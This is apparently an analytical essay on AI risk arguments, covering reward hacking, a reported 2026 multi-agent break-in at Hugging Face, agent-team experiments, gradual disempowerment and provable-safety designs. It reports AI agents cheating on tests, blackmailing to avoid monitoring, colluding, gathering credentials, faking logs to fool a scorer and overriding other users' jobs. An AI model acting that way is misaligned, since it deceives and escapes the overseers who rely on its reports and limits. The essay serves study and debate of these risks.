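The claim that ordinary AI systems can develop harmful goals has three versions, which people often conflate. The weakest, "some misalignment", is that systems sometimes pursue unintended aims, as when a chatbot flatters its users. The second, "power-seeking misalignment", is that a system tries to get access, resources or freedom from oversight that nobody gave it. The strongest is that a system will have goals that give no weight to human survival, so it would let everyone die for a slight gain. Power-seeking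 could be enough to permanently disempower humanity, but extinction usually requires the strongest version to be true as well.

### How a score becomes a goal

A training algorithm needs a number, so developers can't give it their intentions directly. If they want working software, they have to write tests and count how many each program passes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as compressing a rich set of values into a much simpler form.

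Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the tests, whether or not the software works. If the network writes a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers, the algorithm reinforces that trick just as it would reinforce good programming. Over thousands of tasks, the network may also learn a more general habit, such as finding out how someone will check the work, because it raises the score on many tasks.

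Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

The boat program had no malice, and a language model doesn't need any to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation can produce cheating in an otherwise well-behaved model. A system doesn't need to be conscious to have a goal either. In the sense that matters here, it has a goal if it picks actions that tend to bring about some result and tries another way when one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

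A program can score well on tests without doing what its developers intended. Suppose a model writes programs, and its developers run ten tests on each one. 89% of its attempts are mediocre programs that pass six tests and would handle 60% of real cases. Another 10% are good programs that pass nine tests and would handle 90% of real cases. The last 1% are fakes that print the expected answers, so they pass all ten tests but handle no real cases. The developers keep whichever attempt passes the most tests.

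| Attempts to choose from | Average test score | Average share of real cases handled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 62% |
| 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 96% | 33% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Choosing from ten attempts helps because the winner is usually a good program. But among a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance of at least one fake, and a fake always wins. The test score keeps rising, so developers who watched only the score would think the model was still improving. Reinforcement learning goes further by making the winning behaviour more common, until the model's first attempt is usually a fake.

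Better measurement would fix the problem in this example. If the developers added hidden tests that the fakes failed, choosing from a hundred attempts would give them a program that handles 90% of real cases. But they can write such tests only for the kinds of cheating they have thought of, and a more capable system can find more ways to cheat.

### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on programming tests is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes more worrying if learning to cheat also changes how a system behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available language model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that correct programs would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Across five repeats of the training, the models that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost always.

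They then looked for bad behaviour unrelated to programming. Another AI put each model through simulated situations and rated it on eight kinds of misconduct. In a separate test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Averaged over all ten measures, the models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse. Models that practised on a version of the problems without loopholes showed no such change.

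A small change to the instructions prevented most of the damage. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but otherwise it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. So learning to cheat doesn't seem to cause other bad behaviour by itself. Their explanation is that the model has already learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, so when training makes it a cheater, it also picks up some of that other behaviour.

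They also tried to break that association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and harmless. The model then expressed this view, even when questioners argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with overall misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

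This was one model in one artificial setting, and attempts to get the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment with openly available models (*Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*). The models learned to cheat, but a reader pointed out that misconduct was rare on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable didn't measurably help on that test. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case in which cheating didn't lead to anything much worse.

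*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a narrower kind of spread, in which reinforcing mild cheating can make models cheat in other contexts too. It also reports tests of existing models on tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of these tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and two others cheated on fewer than 10%, though some may have realised that they were being tested. This second group includes models both older and newer than Claude Sonnet 4.0, so the tendency doesn't simply grow as models improve, and developers can apparently do a good deal to reduce it.

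### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important evidence came from an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI gave each agent a piece of software and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and OpenAI meant each to work alone, without internet access. Three investigators later spent six days at the company reading about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, including the agents' notes on what to do next and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

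Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that the other agents could also reach, and they replied. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and signed messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

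Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the flag by the wrong route. They therefore tried to find a way to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how it worked.

METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. For roughly another 30, the main motive was finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Helping other agents was a motive for 21. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

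So the agents pursued the score, or what they took to be the score, long after it had lost any connection to the task. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. The company thinks this may have contributed to the break-in. The outside investigators didn't examine the training, so this part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

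Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as score-chasing. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents are supposed to work together. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might help the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour, since access helps with almost any goal. The incident is therefore evidence of power-seeking as well as cheating, though on a small scale and for a trivial purpose.

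The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent in what they objected to. While the agents were using a hacked computer, one vetoed a plan to send a researcher a polite email asking for access to data, which it considered manipulative. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

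The agents of 2026 were not superintelligent, but with enough time and a way to communicate, they organised an attack that no human had asked for on another company. They wanted to pass a test, and there is little sign that they had any lasting wish to disempower people. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own commands, but these were small trials of a way to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

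That finding is less certain than the number of agents. The investigators couldn't read millions of words themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that these copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that the copies had been deceptive.

The test conditions were also unusual, in that OpenAI had left out many of the protections it uses for customers. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. This is good news for people who use ChatGPT, but the underlying model's good behaviour seems to depend heavily on its circumstances.

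Before the break-in, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to remove. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the agents have this motive because developers train them to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem.

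### Familiar motives

The misbehaviour observed so far looks rather human, and Collier uses this in *More Was Possible* to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI systems to develop goals that are alien to us. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users coming back, which is profitable. "Sydney", a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became notorious in 2023 for trying to break up a journalist's marriage, as a jealous human might. Collier points out that the most advanced systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. Developers were also reasonably successful at removing behaviour like Sydney's.

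The Hugging Face agents, which appeared a year after her review, fit this description well. They went along with the group, pressured one another into making sacrifices, and excused their own behavior on the grounds that everyone else was doing the same.

Collier also notes that Yudkowsky was already predicting alien values in 2006, when he expected people to write AI systems by hand. The book now supports the same prediction with the fact that developers grow AI systems through training and can't write morals into them. The prediction could still be right, but if Yudkowsky would have made it however people built AI, the fact that they use training adds little support.

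Her point mostly counts against the strongest claim, that AI systems will place no value on human survival. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they will seek power, since wanting power is a very human motive. Human-sounding reasons also don't prove that a system has human-like goals, because a system trained on millions of human explanations will probably produce similar ones whatever its goals are.

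### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to stop behaving in familiar ways once they have options they never had in training, and they compare this to birth control. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants by giving them desires, such as the desire for sex, that usually led to children. Contraception let people satisfy that desire without having children. Similarly, an AI might appear to want what its developers reward until it becomes powerful enough to get what it really wants in another way.

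*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to the book, objects that most people still want children, and that many specifically want their own and wouldn't go to a sperm bank to get a genetically superior father. So something close to what evolution selected for has survived an enormous change in circumstances, and perhaps what developers train for will too.

Both sides are right about people. Most people want children, but in many countries they have too few to replace themselves, and hardly any man donates to as many sperm banks as possible, as someone who wanted the most descendants would. Evolution is therefore a discouraging precedent if alignment requires an AI to have exactly the intended goal, but a fairly encouraging one if something close is good enough.

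Unlike evolution, AI developers can inspect their results and correct them by retraining. Language models also understand what an instruction is before anyone trains them to follow one, while early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about. But developers reward whatever looks good to the grader, so they can also train a system to pretend. A single analogy with this many differences is a reason to worry, but it can't show that failure is nearly certain.

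### Whether instruction-following generalises

The best evidence for optimism is that models already follow instructions in settings well beyond those they were trained on. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes research in which models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also followed them in other languages and in programming. This is probably because they had already learned the concept of following instructions in pretraining, and needed only a little more training to act on it.

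Trusting an AI powerful enough to do whatever it wants is a much bigger step. The essay calls this the "god emperor test" and says most humans would fail it. But it argues that developers don't have to build such a system themselves. They could train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert a year, where people can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They could then ask those agents to build a system trustworthy on two-year tasks, and so on. At no stage would anyone have to align a system vastly smarter than themselves.

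The outcome depends mainly on whether mistakes are corrected along the way. Suppose each system has a 95% chance of building a trustworthy successor, and nothing repairs a failure. After twenty generations, the chance that the latest system is trustworthy is only 36%. At 99% per generation, it is 82%. According to the essay, the odds should be better than this because a mostly trustworthy system would help correct the flaws in the next one, so mistakes could shrink from one generation to the next.

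Critics replied in the comments that this assumes the problem is already solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Software can catch some of that cheating, but nobody can check as reliably whether an AI's alignment research is sound or is secretly helping it escape oversight. Another recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell that it wasn't.

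The Hugging Face break-in supports the critics on one point. The agents understood the instruction to use only the specified flaw and discussed it at length, but they didn't reliably obey it when it kept them from getting a passing score. They spent days trying to get around it. A year-long research project would offer many such temptations. The agents that refused to join in, and the effect of ChatGPT's usual instructions, suggest that better training and better conditions can still help a great deal.

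The essay concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. A reader objected that people can be uncertain simply because they haven't seen the argument yet. For example, someone asked for the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, might think every digit is equally likely. But the last digit has to be 0, because one of those numbers is 10. Anyone can check that answer in a few seconds, whereas people who have studied the argument about AI for years still disagree about it.

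### Goals that leave no room for people

Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why a misaligned AI would let everyone die. Collier quotes their answer that a future full of flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to achieve "strange alien purposes", so an AI would no more happen to create such a future than people happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

This follows if the AI's goals have nothing to do with people. But developers train these systems on human writing, to carry out human requests, and reward them for human approval. The resulting goals may be badly wrong and still involve people. A very powerful AI could probably keep humanity alive with little effect on its other aims, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to prevent extinction.

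A distorted concern could also be disastrous. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the example of an AI that replaces humans with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. This AI would care about something it had learned from people, but it wouldn't need living people to get it.

No experiment has yet produced a system that knowingly accepts human extinction as a consequence of pursuing a lasting goal of its own, and it is hard to see how one could test for this safely. Extinction would be nearly certain only if almost every AI capable of taking over had no concern for living people, or had concern too weak or distorted to protect them. The claim that there is a serious risk of catastrophe requires much weaker assumptions, because an AI that seeks power and won't give it back could permanently disempower people without wishing them harm.

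## Routes to catastrophe without an AI seizing power

People could gradually hand over their power to AI systems that do what their owners ask, or someone could ask an obedient AI to help with mass murder. Unlike the classic story, in which an AI takes power against people's wishes, these routes to catastrophe don't need a rogue AI, a fast takeoff or a secret plan. They depend on how companies, governments and individuals use the technology.

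### How people could lose control gradually

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that he thought a sudden takeover unlikely. He worried instead that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. For example, if a city tells an AI to reduce reported crime, the AI might prevent burglaries, or it might make them tedious to report. If every institution relies on such figures, the figures can keep improving while life gets worse. Christiano added that training might also produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. That would be a form of power-seeking, but the measurement problem doesn't depend on it.

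Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at Berkeley, described in 2023 how competing automated companies could eventually form a "production web" that supplies all its own needs. A company that automates its management can act faster, and it can trade faster still with companies that have done the same. The companies in the web would have no commercial reason to protect people, because they would no longer need human workers or customers.

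Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument from companies to governments and culture. They start from the claim that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because institutions can't run without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people both to work and to buy. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, which they sometimes refuse to do.

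Even if every machine follows its instructions, AI could remove the need that companies and governments have for people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and police. If machines do most of the work, most people lose their main source of income, and companies earn more by selling to whoever has the money, including other automated companies. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. Once drones and software replace soldiers and police, there may be nobody left to refuse an order, and the government can predict and stop protests more easily.

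Competition makes it hard for cautious people to avoid handing decisions to AI. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge of its decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other half lets AI decide and grows by 15%. After twenty years, the cautious companies' share of the industry has fallen to 14%, even though no company has changed its policy. Countries face similar pressure if they fear losing wars or markets to rivals that automate.

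The example depends on cautious companies growing more slowly than those run by AI. The cautious companies might do better if AI managers make expensive mistakes, or if customers and insurers insist on human supervision. A law could also hold every company to the same rule, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence lawmakers. They also point out that remedies can have side effects. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes.

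The closest real examples are "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments are less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway found oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so there is no example yet of a government that can do without nearly all of its people.

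### When the loss becomes permanent

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may get richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. The cautious companies in the example are in this position, since they grow to 2.7 times their original size over twenty years. In the absolute kind, people struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy is booming.

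Either kind is reversible as long as people have a realistic way back. For Sienicki and Sienicki, that means the right to reverse a decision, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can make the change.

A country that has automated its office work can vote to hire people again, although this gets harder as fewer people learn the necessary skills. The point of no return is most likely the automation of military force, because until then a government that ignores its citizens has to worry about whether its soldiers will obey. Even after the army is automated, people keep some bargaining power until robots can also do all the repairs.

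If a dictator or a few company owners command the machines, most people lose their say over the future, but some humans still control it. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if those rulers also came to depend on AI decisions they could no longer check or reverse.

Showing that people would go extinct requires a further argument. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction plausible because machines might outbid people for land and energy, and markets might stop producing what people need to survive. They quote Critch, who is far more confident. In 2024 he estimated an additional 50% chance that people gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. He expected the last people to die most likely between 2040 and 2050.

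But keeping people alive could be cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of its output would pay for everything people consume today. For everyone to die, the machines would have to leave people less than that, and no owner, charity or government that cared about them could be influential enough to change that. Farmland and clean air don't grow with the economy, though, and machines might use up or pollute both. Still, the gradual route is a much stronger argument for permanent disempowerment than for extinction.

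### Descendants, property and resistance

Robin Hanson, who doubted the sudden takeover in 2008, isn't very worried about a gradual handover either. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, and says people are "othering" them if they fear them much more than they fear future humans. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson expects companies to make AIs that think roughly like humans, so that they fit into human jobs, and expects the law to restrain them as it restrains people. He also argues that human values have changed so much in the past that distant generations would have strange values even without AI.

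Hanson thinks people could prosper alongside AIs they don't control, provided they own enough. AIs are easy to copy, so competition among them would keep their wages close to the cost of running them, and people who owned other assets could do well. He acknowledges that most people today live on their wages and wealth might shift to AIs and their owners fairly suddenly.

Savings might not protect people for long. If someone's savings grow by 3% a year while the prices of land and energy rise by 6%, after 25 years the savings buy about half as much of either. A landowner avoids this problem, but only as long as courts and police enforce the title. Carlsmith objects that Hanson is too quick to assume the law will still protect people once AIs have most of the hard power. Carlsmith also thinks that if human values would drift somewhere terrible even without AI, that is a reason to take more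 care over the future, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay added in Hanson's defence that AIs might not unite against people, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. That would make a joint revolt less likely, but it is less reassuring about a gradual loss of control, which can happen while AIs compete with one another.

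People might also resist. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in them slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements to form for and against AI, and countries to take different approaches. The expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds it.

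Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička is right that they don't show it would fail everywhere. But a country that restrains AI for a decade and then falls behind its rivals may only have delayed the outcome. Upheaval could also make things worse if it frightened governments into automating their police sooner.

Another reply concerns the speed of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. With Rishi Bommasani, they now call it transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks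 with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

If they are right, voters and regulators will have more time to react. But Kulveit and colleagues already assume that AI improves in small steps, so slow change mostly postpones their scenario unless people use the time well. Some of the delay also comes from the regulators, doctors and managers whose influence is at stake. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, want to make drug testing faster. Human control will depend on whether such reforms can remove the delay without also removing the people who can say no.

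### Experiments on groups of agents

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could go wrong even if each of its AI systems behaves well. Researchers have begun to test a small version of this idea by checking whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost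 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and keeping costs down.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the software. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or about 17 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for the two weaker models. When the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. How well a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

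Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap.

That figure probably overstates how well the explanation works. Testing and discovery accounted for only about 30% of the gap, and attempting to fix the software is so close to the final result that it explains little. The AI that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker.

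Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought most teams close to or above the level of a single agent.

Agents that work for different people have further problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) wrote 77 scenarios in which several users needed a limited resource, such as a computing budget, clinic appointments or a group food order. Sometimes one agent served everyone, and sometimes each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

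Separate agents did worse on average than a single coordinator in all four kinds of scenario. When they shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 agents never did. When Claude agents arranged group orders and bookings, they made up claims about people in more than half of the trials, according to an AI judge.

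Much of this was fixable. In the clinic scenarios, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Groups sharing a computing budget improved when they had a leader.

The failures were small and the settings artificial, so the experiments provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. They do show that testing agents one at a time can miss serious problems. Many of the successful remedies required someone with authority over the group, or rules that every agent received. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but rival companies and countries would first have to agree on who makes the rules.

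### Obedient AI and its users

The other route begins with a person who wants to cause harm. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people pay too much attention to whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) escapes human control. He is worried about the power it would give whoever uses it.

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, observes that deep knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics made much of modern electronics and medicine possible, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would speed up discovery in general, and it might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such a recipe exists the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows whether it is true, but if it is, an AI that perfectly obeys every user could be more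 dangerous than one that often fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use such a recipe if they could follow it. If only a thousand experts could follow it, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any of them would use it. If AI enabled ten million people to follow it, about ten of them would use it.

Nielsen's real example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, some with scientific training. It made nerve gas and attacked the public several times in the 1990s, killing dozens. A historian he quotes says police found enough of the gas to kill over four million people. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. The laboratory trial with 153 novices doesn't settle whether it would, because Nielsen is talking about much more capable systems.

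AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen considers this protection unstable, because other developers can leave it out and users can sometimes remove it. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars someone could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems without the limits on consumer products.

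Nielsen argues that alignment research brings the danger closer. Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, although he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

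This charge depends on what would have happened without their work. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots usable, so they might soon have found another method. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that capable agents with poor alignment are dangerous in their own right. Nielsen accepts that controlling AI may be useful. He compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs some but will swim worse if they train nothing else.

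The objection he respects most is that society will adapt, for example by screening orders for dangerous materials and using AI for defence. He agrees that adaptation has worked for thousands of inventions, but he doubts that institutions could keep up with superintelligence, and he points out that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. His argument therefore still depends on dangerous abilities spreading faster than defences against them, which is a weaker assumption than a fast takeoff.

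Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort possible disasters by who, if anyone, intended to kill. "Omnicide" in the title of Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, means the killing of all or almost all humans. They tell one story for each of five cases:

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and consumers, and turn farmland over to solar panels | Most of the remaining people |
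| Governments | Countries give drone fleets automatic rules for retaliation, and a small clash escalates | Almost everyone |
| A company | Robotics companies fight governments, and one releases a disease to which it holds the vaccine | Most people |
| A small group | Terrorists and their AI assistants rehearse an attack in a simulated world | Most or all people |
| AI itself | A social media AI obtains a more powerful system, wins a war and later uses living things as raw material | Everyone |

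The five cases cover every possibility, because either someone intends a mass killing or no one does. This doesn't make any of them likely, but it shows that the classic scenario, in which an AI itself intends to kill, is only one of five. When the killers are governments, companies or terrorists, the machines may be doing what people told them to do.

The story in which no one intends to kill is a less convincing example of harm from obedient AI. When people revolt, the robots kill them as pests, which is hard to reconcile with alignment to human interests in general. Three of the other stories could leave survivors, so they would need more steps to end in extinction. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would involve no killing.

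### What alignment would leave unsolved

Even guaranteed alignment of every AI system would not rule out these routes to catastrophe. A drone fleet aligned with a general's intentions will fight a war if he decides to start one. Aligned systems will also help if ten thousand companies each decide to replace their staff, and the combined result may be one that none of the companies wanted.

Someone could define alignment more broadly, as serving humanity as a whole. An AI aligned in this sense might refuse to fight the war. But people disagree about what is good for humanity, and a government that wants obedient drones will try to build them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, pointed out that safety would have to hold for every superintelligent system anyone builds, including those from developers with a very different idea of what "safe" means.

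Guaranteed alignment would still help a great deal. It would prevent an AI from seizing power against its developers' and users' wishes, and people could trust AI advice much more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests when events move too fast for humans to follow. How much danger would remain depends on whose estimates are used. Bentham's Bulldog thought terrible harm from deliberate misuse was about three times as likely as doom from misaligned AI, so by his estimates the guarantee would remove the smaller of these two dangers.

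Other protections have to come from outside the AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Nielsen wants people to build governance and defensive technology outside the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. Such rules would cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries might not adopt them unless their rivals did too. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

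## What a guarantee of alignment would have to prove

A guarantee can remove only the dangers that its proof covers, and people who talk about "provably safe AI" have very different proofs in mind. Some of these would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, and others would hardly affect it.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The most ambitious kind of guarantee is a universal one, which would prove that an AI will behave well in every situation it could meet. The proof would need a complete definition of good behaviour, which nobody knows how to write, and an argument that holds whatever the world is like. Some guarantees of this kind are also mathematically impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for some policies, no program can block every forbidden output while allowing every permitted one.

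A risk bound is a more modest guarantee. It is a proof that the chance of a defined harm is below a stated number, and it covers only that harm. The number has to be very small if many systems are running. If a thousand AI systems were each proven to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the overall chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 10% every year.

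A component proof covers only one part of a system. For example, people have proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, meets its specification. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that seL4 and other proved components held up when professional attackers tried to break into real systems that used them, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs can rule out flaws that an AI might otherwise exploit. But an operating system with no flaws will still run a harmful program, so a component proof shows little about what an AI will do.

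Most serious proposals aim for a bound on risk. They rely on a provable safety property instead of alignment, so the bound doesn't require the AI to have good intentions.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known design for obtaining a risk bound. It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what the AI's outputs would cause. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or each thing it proposes to do, meets the specification according to the world model. Together they support a single claim:

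*If the world behaves as the model describes, the chance that this system breaks the specification is at most p.*

The claim can mislead people if the model is false, if the specification leaves out the harm they care about, or if the verifier makes a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
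|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None, because the proof holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No number at all | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

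Having no world model can be the weakest option or the strongest, depending on what is being proved. A proof that a program always sorts a list correctly needs no facts about the outside world, but a proof that an AI won't hurt anyone needs facts about people, who are hard to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the AI's action is safe in every case. This avoids false confidence, but if the list includes an engineer obeying any instruction that arrives by email, the verifier will have to block a lot of harmless emails.

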